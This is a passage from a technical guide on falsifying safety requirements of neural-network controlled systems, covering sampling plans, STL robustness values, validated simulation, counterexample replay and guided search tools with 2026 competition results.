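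A grid repeats values, so those 10,000 runs try only ten different values of each variable. If a violation depends only on whether one variable is in the top 1.46 per cent of its range, the grid misses it, because the highest grid value is at 95 per cent of the range, and all 10,000 runs pass. Ten thousand runs with starting states drawn uniformly at random try 10,000 different values of that variable and are practically certain to find the violation. Ramezani and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bergstra and Bengio, who tuned the settings of machine-learning programs. Random trials worked better than grid trials because only a few settings mattered, and which ones mattered varied from case to case.

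Low-discrepancy points are a compromise, generated by a fixed rule that fills the box evenly without lining the points up in rows. The simplest such rule, the van der Corput sequence, covers the interval from 0 to 1 in the order 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8 and so on. In the original two-neuron example, its first counterexample is 127/128, at the 127th run. That is more than the roughly 68 runs that uniform draws need on average, but fewer than the 204 they need for a 95 per cent chance of finding a counterexample. The run-count formula does not apply to the sequence because its points are not independent.

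Starting some runs from corners and others from uniformly drawn states guards against the failures of using either method alone. For two of the examples, the table gives the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of a hit.

| How each start is chosen | Top tenth of every range, four dimensions | Spike inside a one-dimensional set |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the whole set | about 30,000 | about 240 |
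| At random from the corners | 47 | never |
| Half the time each way | 95 | about 480 |

The mixture needs at most twice as many runs as uniform draws alone, because half of its draws are still uniform. In the four-dimensional example, it needs about 1/300 as many.

Corners become less useful as dimensions are added, because there are 2^d of them in d dimensions. That is 64 for the airplane, 4,096 in 12 dimensions and about a million in 20. Beyond about ten dimensions, a batch can usually try only some of the corners, so an engineer's knowledge of which combination is dangerous becomes more valuable.

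### Disturbances that change during a run

A disturbance adds at least one dimension to the search, and many more if it can change over time. The competition's unicycle problem, a simple model of a car, has a four-dimensional initial set and a small error, w, in the car's acceleration. JuliaReach's developers treat w as an unknown constant, so each run requires choosing five numbers, four for the starting state and one for w. If w could take a new value in each of the 50 control periods, each run would require 54.

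The falsification category limits this growth by fixing how often inputs may change. In the versions with a prescribed input format, a magnet's target position has three constant segments and a pacemaker's rate setting has five. The leading car in a line of five has 20 segments each for throttle and brake, or 40 numbers. Trying every combination of their minimum and maximum values would take about a trillion runs. The Stanford AI Lab notes more generally that the space of disturbance trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

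Another drawback of drawing every value independently is that the values tend to cancel out. Suppose the unicycle's error can be anywhere between −0.0001 and 0.0001. An error held at its maximum for 10 seconds would change the speed by 0.001 if the controller did not react. Fifty independent uniform draws over the same period would typically change it by about 0.00008, roughly a twelfth as much. Even if every draw were at one extreme or the other, with random signs, the typical change would be only a seventh of that from a constant extreme. A batch should therefore include runs in which the disturbance stays at an extreme throughout.

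In VerticalCAS, the choice of disturbance can change the verification result. After most advisories the pilot may pick one of three accelerations, which allows up to 3^10, or 59,049, sequences over ten steps. For tools that cannot handle them all efficiently, the organisers suggest two fixed rules: always take the middle acceleration, or always take the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement under the first rule and refuted it under the second. The second rule may still miss the worst sequence, because a choice that reduces the distance now may lead to a better advisory a second later.

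### CORA's random simulation

CORA performs this step with simulateRandom, which takes a model, an initial set, a time limit and the number of starting states, called points. It has three sampling methods.

The default, "standard", offers the most control over extremes. fracVert sets the share of starting states that CORA draws from the corners of the initial set, and fracInpVert sets the share of input values it draws from the corners of the uncertain input set, which can represent disturbances. nrConstInp sets the number of constant pieces in each input signal, so a value of 1 holds the disturbance constant for the whole run.

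An example by Althoff and colleagues uses seven starting states, half of them from corners. The input has ten constant pieces over 5 seconds, each with every value at an extreme. Seven runs can show how a system moves, but they are a weak test. In the original two-neuron example, seven uniform draws would find the violation only about 10 per cent of the time.

The share of starting states drawn from corners can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose a batch has 100 starting states, half of them drawn uniformly from the corners, and only one corner is a counterexample. The probability that the batch includes that corner is about 96 per cent in four dimensions and about 1 per cent in 12.

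Althoff and colleagues describe the standard method as having an "undefined distribution", so a user can't assume that the probability of drawing a failing start equals the failing share of the initial set. The run counts above assume uniform draws and therefore don't apply. CORA's separate randPoint operation draws points from a set and has a "uniform" option, which may take longer. To get starts with a known distribution, a user can draw them with randPoint and simulate each one individually.

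The "gaussian" method draws values from a normal distribution, so they fall near the middle of the set more often than near its corners. The setting p_conf is the probability that a drawn value lies within the set. It must be less than 1, so some draws can fall outside. A violation from a start outside the initial set is not a counterexample, so users should check that the starting state and disturbance of each violating run are permitted.

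The third method, "rrt", uses rapidly exploring random trees, which extend earlier runs towards unvisited parts of the state space. This adaptive search needs a reachable set as one of its settings, so it is poorly suited to simulations that come before any reachability analysis.

### A default plan and what to record

For a problem with up to about six dimensions, a reasonable default batch contains:

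1. One run from the centre of the initial set, mainly to catch mistakes in the model.
2. One run from every corner, starting with the corner that physical reasoning suggests is the most dangerous.
3. 299 runs from independent uniform draws, which have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation if at least 1 per cent of the initial set fails.

In four dimensions this makes 316 runs. They are certain to include a counterexample if any corner is one, and likely to include one if a moderately large part of the interior fails. They will probably miss a small failing region in the interior. If 0.01 per cent of the set fails, the uniform runs have only a 3 per cent chance of hitting it. Lowering the target from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the number of uniform runs to 2,995, and the break-even rule can help decide whether that is worth the extra time.

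If the model includes a disturbance, each corner needs at least two runs, one with the disturbance held at its minimum and one at its maximum. Each uniformly sampled start should have a new disturbance, which stays constant in some runs and changes during others. With more than about ten dimensions, a random selection of corners can replace the full list.

The records should keep the uniform runs separate from the rest, because a later estimate of how much of the initial set could still fail needs independent draws from a known distribution. It is also best to settle the plan before seeing any results. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen do so in their method for validating driver-assistance systems, which first specifies the perturbation range and performance criteria, then the minimum number of samples. Khandait and colleagues report a similar rule for the falsification category's freely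 chosen inputs, that the problem's specification should justify a tool's settings, without extra knowledge about the solutions. A corner picked because it failed last time is a useful regression test, but it is weak evidence of how well the batch would do on a new controller.

Each run's record should include the starting state, how it was chosen, the full disturbance signal with its switching times, and the outcome. The log for the whole batch should record the random seed, the versions of the model, network and software, the solver's tolerances, and the number of runs that crashed or stopped early. Leaving out the crashed runs could hide violations, since a state that grows without limit may crash the solver.

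Khandait and colleagues show why a report of a violation should include the inputs that caused it. Entrants in the falsification category must submit these input signals, and Khandait then checks whether they really break the requirement. Such a check can fail if the logged values are rounded. In the original two-neuron example, a start of 0.9854 leads to a next state of 1.2007, which violates the limit of 1.2. If the start is rounded to three decimals, 0.985, the next state is 1.1925, which is within the limit.

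## Checking a run and confirming its violation

A simulated run is a table of times and states. To check it, a program has to turn the requirement into a calculation on that table. A calculation that returns a number is more useful than one that returns only "pass" or "fail", because the number also shows how large a numerical error would have to be to change the verdict.

### The robustness value

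If x must stay at or below 1.2, the margin at time t is 1.2 − x(t). The robustness value of a run is its smallest margin:

minimum over t of 1.2 − x(t)

A run that peaks at 1.09 has a robustness value of 0.11. A run that peaks at 1.295 has a value of −0.095, and a negative value means the run violates the requirement.

In the competition's navigation problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle that covers 1 to 2 in both x and y. The robot is clear of the obstacle if at least one coordinate is outside that range, so the margin is the largest of the four numbers 1 − x, x − 2, 1 − y and y − 2. At the point (2.3, 1.5) the margin is 0.3, and at (1.9, 1.5) it is −0.1. The robustness value is again the smallest margin over the run.

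The robot's goal covers −0.5 to 0.5 in both directions, and both coordinates must be inside that range at once. The margin is therefore the smallest of x + 0.5, 0.5 − x, y + 0.5 and 0.5 − y. The robot must be in the goal at exactly 6 seconds, so the robustness value is the margin at that time. Under the looser requirement of reaching the goal by a deadline, one moment inside the goal would be enough, and the robustness value would be the largest margin up to the deadline.

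Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a notation for combining such conditions over time. Each formula has a robustness value that a program can compute from the values of its parts:

| Formula | When it holds | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| not p | p fails | minus the value of p |
| p and q | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| p or q | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
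| always p, from a to b | p holds at every time from a to b | the smallest value of p in that period |
| eventually p, from a to b | p holds at some time from a to b | the largest value of p in that period |

Fainekos and Pappas proposed graded values of this kind for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a run satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. If the value is zero, the run may or may not satisfy the formula.

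The single-pendulum requirement, that the angle stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second, is an "always" formula. Its robustness value is the smallest value that either the angle or 1 minus the angle takes in that period. Every permitted start has an angle between 1 and 1.175, so a check that began at time zero would reject almost every run. According to Althoff and colleagues, a specification in CORA applies at all times unless the user gives it an interval.

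A formula can also contain other formulas. In one problem from the falsification category, a neural network moves a magnet to a target position. According to Khandait and colleagues, whenever the magnet is too far from its target between 1 and 37 seconds, it must come close enough within 2 seconds and then stay there for 1 second. "Close enough" means within 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the target value, or 0.065 for a target of 2. The simulation must last for the sum of the time bounds, 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, because a shorter run may leave the formula undecided.

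These calculations can miss a failed simulation. If a state grows without limit, the rest of the table may contain "not a number" entries. Testing whether such an entry is greater than 1.2 returns false, so the run appears to pass. MATLAB's min function also skips these entries by default. The program should therefore first check that the table covers the whole period and contains only finite numbers.

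### Between the samples

The table contains states only at certain instants, while most requirements apply at every moment. Suppose x follows the curve

x(t) = 1.21 − 40(t − 0.525)²

near its peak, and the table has an entry every 0.05 seconds. The entries at 0.50 and 0.55 seconds are both 1.185, so the sampled robustness value is 0.015 and the run seems to pass. In between, x peaks at 1.21 and stays above the limit of 1.2 for about 0.03 seconds. The true value is −0.01. With an entry every 0.01 seconds, the table would include 1.209 and the check would catch the violation.

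Interpolating between samples doesn't necessarily help. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a program that computes robustness values. The program can treat a signal as continuous in time, but it assumes that the signal stays constant between samples. Joining the samples with straight lines is also common, but a straight line between two values of 1.185 never rises above 1.185.

If the rate at which x can change is limited, a large enough margin at the samples rules out a violation between them. If two neighbouring samples are h seconds apart and x changes by at most L per second, x can rise above the higher sample by at most Lh/2. In the example, L is 2 and h is 0.05, so the sampled margin has to be at least 0.05, and a margin of 0.015 is too small. With samples 0.01 seconds apart, a margin of 0.01 is enough. Fainekos and Pappas develop this idea for temporal logic in *Robust sampling for MITL specifications*.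 They show that if the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and the samples satisfy the formula with enough margin, the continuous signal satisfies it too.

Goals produce the opposite error. Suppose a robot must pass through the region from 0.95 to 1.05 and moves at a speed of 3, so it crosses the region in about 0.03 seconds. If one sample puts it at 0.93 and the next, 0.05 seconds later, at 1.08, the check reports a miss because both samples are outside the region, even though the robot passed through it. Joining the samples with a straight line would correct this error, but holding each sample constant until the next would not.

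Checking a run only at sampled times can therefore miss a violation of a simple "always" requirement, but any violation it finds is real, because one bad sample is enough to break the requirement. For a simple "eventually" requirement, the check can report a false violation if the run meets the requirement only between samples, but it cannot miss a real one. Both errors are possible for formulas that nest "always" and "eventually", such as the magnet's.

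Solvers such as ode45 take longer steps where the motion is smooth, so the gaps between entries can vary within a run. Requesting output at closely spaced times is safer, as is having the solver search for when x crosses the limit. This search can still fail if x crosses the limit and returns within a single step. Discrete-time problems such as VerticalCAS avoid the issue because their requirements apply only at each step.

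### Why a simulated violation can be spurious

A spurious violation is one that appears in the simulation but not in the model under test. One cause is integration error. For example, suppose x' = −x and x(0) = 1. After 0.1 seconds, the exact solution is about 0.9048, but a crude solver that follows the initial slope for the whole step gets 0.9. If x must be at least 0.902 at that time, the simulation violates the requirement but the exact solution does not. Two steps of half the length give 0.9025, which meets the requirement.

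The robustness value shows how much error of this kind a verdict can withstand. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if small changes in the state cause proportionally small changes in each basic condition, the same holds for the robustness value of the whole formula. For "x at most 1.2", an error of up to 0.005 throughout the run changes the value by at most 0.005. In the cruise-control problem, the margin is the distance between the cars minus 10 minus 1.4 times the following car's speed. An error of 0.001 in both positions and in that speed can change the value by up to 0.0034. A violation is safe from numerical error if its value is further below zero than the largest possible change. But an ordinary solver only estimates its error, so this comparison can support a verdict but not prove it.

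Rounding errors are usually much smaller. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so a program would report that the sum exceeds an upper limit of 0.3. The excess is in the seventeenth decimal place and rarely matters by itself, but the closed loop can magnify it. Above 0.95, the original two-neuron example multiplies any error in the state by 20.5 in a single step. In VerticalCAS, the network scores nine possible advisories and the system issues the one with the highest score. If two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change the advisory and send the aircraft on a different path.

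Timing errors arise because the network changes its output abruptly at each reading. If x is changing by 3 per second and a simulated reading is 0.01 seconds late, the network receives a value that is off by 0.03. In the steep part of the two-neuron controller, this error shifts the output by 0.57. The simulator should therefore end a step exactly at every reading and at every jump in the disturbance.

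A violation can also come from a model that differs from the one under test. Some falsification tools deliberately search a simplified copy because it runs faster. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs* (2024) describes Synthify, which replaces the learned controller with a simpler program during the search. Synthify then reruns each violation with the original controller. If the violation is spurious, Synthify adjusts the program to behave more like the controller and continues searching. The method in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also simulates each candidate violation on the actual model and removes spurious ones from the set of inputs before searching again.

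### The single pendulum

For the single pendulum, the tools used different models by accident, or at least for convenience, rather than by design. Three tools proved the requirement with the network's output held constant between readings, while immrax, which supports only continuous feedback, found a violation. Sasaki and colleagues show a run that starts from the upper corner of the initial set, where the angle is 1.175 and growing by 0.2 per second. Half a second later, the angle has still not entered the permitted range.

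A simple system shows how holding the output can change the verdict. Let the plant be x' = u and the controller u = −x, with x starting at 1, and require x to be at most 0.902 after 0.1 seconds. If the controller holds its first output, −1, for the whole period, x falls to exactly 0.9 and meets the requirement. With continuous feedback, the control input weakens as x falls, so x only reaches about 0.9048 and violates the requirement. These are the same two numbers as in the integration example, but here neither is a numerical error, because each is correct for its own model.

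The pendulum may behave similarly. As it swings back towards the permitted range, a held output could keep pushing at the strength that suited an earlier, larger angle. Sasaki and colleagues don't analyse the cause, so this is only a plausible explanation. The margin is probably small, since the requirement was false even with a held output in 2023, when the angle could start as high as 1.2.

The competition's problem specifies a held output, but immrax's run used continuous feedback, so it is not a counterexample. Simulating from the same corner of the initial set with the output held would show this, since the three proofs cover the whole set. More precise integration would only reproduce the same run more accurately.

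### Validated simulation

Validated simulation deals with the numerical causes, integration error and rounding. It follows one run but computes a set at every stage, and each set certainly contains the true state of the model. The procedure is:

1. Start from the violating run's starting state, or from a tiny box around it, and use the same disturbance.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network could give for the states in the current set.
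3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach by the next reading.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole set violates the requirement at some time or the time limit is reached.

A tiny box is sometimes necessary even for a single start, because a computer cannot store a number such as 0.1 exactly.

The simplest way to compute with sets is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds the bounds outwards. Passing these intervals through each layer of the network bounds its output. In a tiny box, most ReLU units are either on for every state or off for every state, so the network usually acts as a linear function and its output is easy to bound. For VerticalCAS, CROWN-Reach also checks that only one advisory can have the highest score. If two could, the simulation would have to follow both.

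For the plant, each step needs a bound on the integration error. In the example x' = −x, if x starts at 1 and the step is 0.1 seconds, we first guess that x stays between 0.9 and 1 during the step. The slope would then be between −1 and −0.9, so x would fall by at most 0.1 and stay between 0.9 and 1. Because this result fits inside the guess, a standard theorem about differential equations guarantees that the true solution does too.

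The guess now gives a much better bound on the state at the end of the step. By Taylor's theorem,

x(0.1) = 1 − 0.1 + 0.005 · x(s)

for some time s during the step. Since x(s) is between 0.9 and 1, x(0.1) is between 0.9045 and 0.905. That is enough to prove that the continuous-feedback system in the previous example breaks its limit of 0.902. One more term of the Taylor series narrows the range to between 0.90483 and 0.90485.

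JuliaReach uses a more general version of this method. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) explain it in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*, which covers another category of the same competition. The tool first computes an ordinary Taylor series without a guarantee and repeats the calculation with intervals to bound the error. It then checks whether the bound is consistent, as in the example. If it isn't, the tool enlarges the bound or shortens the step and tries again. The result is a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error.

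The polynomial is useful because intervals alone don't record how quantities depend on each other. Below 0.95, the two-neuron example computes 1.5x − x, which halves any uncertainty in x. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and multiplies the uncertainty by 2.5 instead. A starting uncertainty of one trillionth would grow to about 0.0001 after 20 steps, which is still usable, and to about 80 million after 50. A polynomial in x combines the terms into 0.5x before computing bounds, so the uncertainty shrinks.

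### Accepting or rejecting the violation

A run is confirmed to violate a safety requirement only if the whole enclosure violates it at some instant. With a limit of 1.2, an enclosure of 1.25 ± 0.005 runs from 1.245 to 1.255, so the true state must be above the limit. An enclosure of 1.203 ± 0.005 runs from 1.198 to 1.208, so the true state is probably above the limit but could be below it.

Confirming a missed goal takes more work because the enclosure must stay outside the goal until the deadline. The tool therefore needs sets that cover the time between steps as well as the steps themselves. In the competition's unicycle problem, simulated runs reach the target only at the last moment. If a similar controller arrived slightly too late, the violation would be hard to confirm because the enclosure would have to fit in the small gap between the car and its target.

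A verification tool such as CORA ordinarily checks whether the enclosure lies entirely inside a given safe set. The enclosure from 1.198 to 1.208 fails this check, but that means only that CORA has not proved the run safe. Confirming a violation requires showing that the enclosure and the safe set do not overlap. Althoff and colleagues describe an operation, isIntersecting, that can show this. In its approximate mode, a result of "true" may be wrong, but "false" still guarantees that the two sets do not overlap.

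If the enclosure only partly violates the requirement, the first option is to narrow it with shorter time steps, a higher-order Taylor series or a smaller starting box. In the original two-neuron example, a start of 0.9855 gives a next state of about 1.203. A box of ±0.00024 around that start gives the inconclusive enclosure of ±0.005, because the system multiplies differences in the starting state by 20.5. Reducing the box to ±0.0001 narrows the enclosure to about ±0.002 and raises its lower bound to 1.2007, just above the limit.

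The second option is to move deeper into the violating region. A start of 0.9878 gives a next state of about 1.25, and the violation can be confirmed even with the wider box. To find such a start, one can simulate a few permitted starts near the first and validate the one with the lowest robustness value. Search methods that minimise this value do this more systematically. Moving to a new start is often the better choice, because any confirmed counterexample refutes the requirement and a clear violation is easier for others to reproduce than a marginal one.

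If neither option works, the run remains unconfirmed. The violation may be a numerical artefact, or the true robustness value may be too close to zero to determine its sign at the available precision.

### Why one point is cheaper than the whole initial set

Validated simulation uses the same methods as reachability analysis, but it works as a quick check because its initial set is so small. Geretti and colleagues note that the difficulty of enclosing nonlinear systems is usually very sensitive to the size of the initial set. The curvature of the equations adds an error that, to a first approximation, grows with the square of the set's width, so a box one hundredth as wide produces about one ten-thousandth of this error per step. A wide set also contains states for which a ReLU unit is on and others for which it is off, and the tool has to enclose both cases.

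In one quadrotor problem, for example, each position and velocity may start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove the requirement for this set. When the range was only −0.004 to 0.004, it succeeded in about 10 seconds at a low precision setting. On the double pendulum, an error tolerance of 0.01 was enough to enclose the one violating run, whereas the 825-second proof for the other controller used a tolerance of one billionth.

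Confirmation can also stop at the first violation, and the enclosure can be fairly wide if the violation is large. An enclosure of ±0.04 would be enough for a run that peaks at 1.25.

Some systems take a long time to enclose even from one point. The Robertson problem, a model of a chemical reaction, starts from a single state, but its mix of fast and slow processes forces a solver to take many small steps. Geretti and colleagues report that JuliaReach took between 25 and 217 seconds on the problem's three versions and needed up to 320,181 steps to cover 40 seconds of simulated time. DynIbex, a tool that encloses the results of Runge–Kutta methods, took between 14 minutes and 1 hour 47 minutes. For such a plant, it makes sense to validate only the run with the clearest violation.

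### Independent replay

In a replay, someone else reruns the reported counterexample, ideally with different software. The competition's falsification category has done this since 2021. In 2026, Khandait checked whether each submitted input broke the requirement, and also whether it was within the permitted range and whether the reported robustness value matched the verdict. Khandait and colleagues saw no sign of cheating and introduced the checks to catch technical and human errors.

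Some results from the tool FalCAuN failed the check because of how it handles time. FalCAuN converts each signal into a string of symbols, with one symbol for every 0.5 to 5 seconds depending on the problem, and mostly ignores what happens in between. The competition samples signals every 0.01 seconds. Khandait and colleagues report that validation failed for "eventually" formulas, for example, which is expected when a system reaches its goal between two of FalCAuN's samples. The current version of FalCAuN can account for the highest and lowest values between its sampling points, which prevents the problem for formulas without nested time operators.

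Another failure came from the file format. In one problem, a controller regulates the mixture of air and fuel in an engine, and the throttle angle must be below 61.2 degrees. The validator correctly rejected some inputs from the tool ARIsTEO because they contained a throttle angle of exactly 61.2. The angles in the original tests were all below the limit, but some were so close that the export rounded them up, because the competition had limited the number of digits to keep the files small.

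Other discrepancies remain unexplained. Part-X, a search method that divides the set of inputs into regions, reported violations of two fuel-control requirements in all ten trials of each, but validation confirmed none of them. Khandait and colleagues plan to investigate the discrepancies and check the validator for bugs. The validator doesn't yet support every model, so a violation may lack confirmation because it couldn't be checked.

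Replay and validated simulation catch different errors. Replay can reveal a wrong input, a misread requirement or a rounded number, but it can miss integration errors because two ordinary solvers may make similar ones. Validated simulation rules out integration errors, but if someone has entered the wrong equation or network, it will confirm a violation in the wrong model. Passing both checks makes a counterexample much more trustworthy than passing only one.

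### What a replayable counterexample contains

Someone who has never seen the original program should be able to reproduce the violation from the saved files. A good run record already includes the starting state, the disturbance, the software versions and the solver's tolerances. The versions matter because CORA's numerical results may vary with the installed version of MATLAB, as Althoff and colleagues warn. A replay also needs:

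- **Every number at full precision.** Seventeen significant digits are enough to recover any double-precision number exactly.
- **The rule for filling in the disturbance and other inputs** between the times at which they change. The same list of values gives different signals if one program holds each value constant and another draws a smooth curve through them.
- **The plant model**, including all its parameters.
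- **The network file and any processing of its output.** In one version of the competition's cart-on-a-spring problem, the force is the network's output minus 10. A replay that leaves out the subtraction tests a different controller.
- **The control period**, and whether the controller holds its output between readings.
- **The requirement as a formula**, with its time bounds and the method for checking it between samples.
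- **The expected result**, meaning the simulated trajectory, the time of the violation and the robustness value.
- **The validated enclosure** at the time of the violation, with the settings that produced it.

CORA's trajectory object has fields for the inputs, states, outputs, times and model, but none for the requirement, the robustness value or the solver's tolerances, so the user has to save those three separately.

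## Searching harder when random runs find nothing

Every simulated run gives a robustness value, which says how far it was from breaking the requirement. Independent random draws ignore these values, so a near miss has no effect on where the next run starts. Guided falsification uses them to choose the next start, which turns the search for a counterexample into a minimisation problem:

minimise ρ(x₀, w) over all permitted starting states x₀ and disturbances w

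Here ρ is the robustness value of the run. The search can stop at the first negative value, since any violation refutes the requirement. If it finds only positive values, the true minimum may still be negative.

Inputs that change during a run must be represented as a finite list of numbers before they can be searched. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example from the competition's automatic transmission. Requirement AT1 is that the car's speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The input is defined by seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and the program interpolates between them, so the search has ten dimensions. The robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

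### One search, step by step

Simulated annealing is one of the oldest guided methods and is still in use. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a random start and compute its robustness value.
2. Propose a new start by changing the current one at random, and simulate it.
3. If the new value is negative, stop and confirm the violation.
4. If the new value is lower than the current one, move to the new start. If it is higher by d, move anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
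5. Lower T a little and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Occasionally moving to a worse start lets the search leave a dip that contains no violation. These moves become rarer as T falls. A start that is worse by 0.075 has a 47 per cent chance of being accepted when T is 0.1, but only about a 0.06 per cent chance when T is 0.01.

In the original two-neuron example, where every start above about 0.9854 is a counterexample, a search might go like this:

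| Simulation | Start | Robustness value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.050 | first start |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.925 | lower, so move |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.000 | higher, and chance says stay |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.800 | lower, so move |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.315 | lower, so move |
| 6 | 0.99 | −0.095 | violation, so stop |

The proposals are invented to show the rules, but the values are exact. Uniform draws need about 68 runs on average to find a counterexample here. Annealing can be much faster because the robustness value falls steadily as the start increases, even far from the strip of counterexamples.

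### Other ways to choose the next run

Evolutionary methods work with a group of candidates instead of one. CMA-ES, the optimiser in the tool ForeSee, draws a group from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them all, and moves and stretches the distribution towards those with the lowest values. The distribution can therefore come to reflect that two variables matter mainly in combination.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the robustness values found so far. For every untried start, the model predicts a robustness value and gives an uncertainty, and the next run starts where the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high. This uses few simulations, but *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) notes that it scales poorly as the number of input values grows.

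A surrogate is an approximation of the closed loop that takes less computation to run. The tool searches the surrogate, tries the best candidate on the real model, and retrains the surrogate if the candidate does not violate the requirement there. ARIsTEO begins with a surrogate fitted to a single run. FalConN, the method of Kötz and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict how the state changes, converts the network into a formula, and gives the formula to an optimiser that can use exact slopes. They tested it on the magnet that a neural network moves to a target position. FalConN found a violation within four rounds in all ten trials on each of two versions of the settling requirement. In one example, the predicted robustness value was −2.13 and the value on the real model was −2.01.

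Those results are hard to compare with the competition's because FalConN may change the target freely every 0.2 seconds, whereas the competition requires at least 3 seconds between jumps. The violations that Kötz and colleagues describe rely on a rapidly changing target. The magnet needs time to settle after each jump, so a target that keeps jumping can cause violations even with a good controller.

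Reinforcement learning builds the input piece by piece. In CRLFal, one network chooses each piece based on the run so far, and another estimates how useful that choice will be. The reward depends on how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, so the networks get feedback during a run as well as at its end. This approach suits disturbances that change over time, but it offers much less when the only choice is the starting state, because each run then involves a single decision.

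Language models can also propose inputs. LLM-Falsifier, a tool from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, gives a model the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier runs, including the moment that determined the robustness value and the outputs at that moment. On six requirements, the model's first simulation typically found a violation, which a numerical optimiser could do only by luck. LLM-Falsifier needed the fewest simulations on average on 14 of 21 requirements. A model can infer from the names "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle makes a car fast, but unnamed variables would give it less information. The transmission problem has also been public since 2015, so it may have been in the model's training data.

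### Sensitivity-guided search

A different approach is to learn how changes in the starting state affect later states. The inverse sensitivity is the change in the starting state that would shift the state at time t by a chosen amount. In the two-neuron example, the next state is half the starting state whenever the starting state is below 0.95, so raising the next state by 0.1 requires raising the starting state by 0.2.

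Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, trained a neural network to estimate this function from 30 to 50 simulated runs. NExG, an improved version by Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, learns only the direction of small changes. To look for a violation, NExG:

1. simulates a random start;
2. picks a random state z in the unsafe region and the time t at which the run comes closest to it;
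3. estimates which way to move the start so that the state at time t moves part of the way towards z;
4. moves the start, returning it to the nearest permitted value if it has left the initial set;
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 a few times, simulates the new start, and continues from there.

Suppose the first start in the two-neuron example is 0.9, which leads to 0.45, and the unsafe target is 1.3. Closing the gap of 0.85 would require raising the start by an estimated 1.7, to 2.6. The second simulation uses the nearest permitted start, 1, which leads to 1.5 and violates the requirement. The search succeeded because the estimate gave the right direction, even though the distance was far too large.

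If the inverse sensitivity were exact, each simulation would reduce the distance to the target by a fixed factor. With settings that halve the distance each time, an exact function would need seven or eight simulations to get within 0.004 of the target from the starting distances in four of Goyal and colleagues' tests. The learned function needed seven to ten. The more strongly the system stretches and squeezes the distances between runs, the more accurate the learned function must be for their convergence theorem to hold. The theorem also assumes that the start can move anywhere, so it does not cover step 4. They warn that convergence can fail badly on chaotic systems. Nobody has bounded the learned function's error, so its estimates cannot support a proof, though they can still direct a search.

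All 20 of the main test systems in *NExG* have neural-network controllers, including versions of cruise control, the unicycle and the double pendulum. On one two-dimensional system, NExG needed 3 simulations on average, compared with 24 for S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool. On a three-dimensional one, the averages were 17 and 39. These figures leave out the 440 runs that NExG simulates for training, 40 from random starts and 400 from points close to them. If each search takes 21 fewer simulations, NExG needs 21 searches to make up for the training runs. It therefore makes most sense when engineers want to test many requirements on the same closed loop, since the learned function does not depend on the requirement. Even without counting the training, sensitivity-guided search is not always faster. Goyal and Duggirala also show cases in which S-TaLiRo beat NeuralExplorer.

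### Plain random search in the 2026 competition

The competition's falsification category compares guided tools with uniform random search. Each tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One of the two input formats lets participants choose the shape of the signals, and the other prescribes it.

Khandait and colleagues report that, with free signals, random search broke AT2 in every trial, after an average of 7.6 simulations. AT2 requires the engine speed to stay below 4,750 for 10 seconds. Breaking AT52, which requires second gear to stay engaged for 2.5 seconds once selected, took an average of 4.1 simulations. If each independent draw has probability p of a hit, the average number of draws needed is 1/p, so these figures suggest hit probabilities of about 13 and 24 per cent respectively. Random search never broke AT1 or CC4, a requirement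 on the gap between the last two cars in a line of five.

The next table shows how many of the ten trials in the prescribed format found a violation and, where all ten did, the mean number of simulations. GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs, and Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation.

| Requirement | Uniform random | CRLFal | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, car speed | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 10 (1) | 5 |
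| AT2, engine speed | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (1) | 10 (13.7) |
| AT54, fourth gear stays engaged | 10 (47.9) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (161) | 10 (37.4) |
| AT6a, low engine speed means low car speed | 10 (156.6) | 10 (33.8) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (304.5) |
| CC4, gap between cars | 0 | 8 | no result | 1 |
| Magnet with neural network | 10 (277.2) | no result | 10 (158.2) | 10 (75.9) |

CRLFal's results are the strongest evidence for guidance. It broke AT1 in every trial and CC4 in eight, although its developers allowed it only 100 simulations per trial instead of 1,500. The successful CC4 trials took 43.6 simulations on average.

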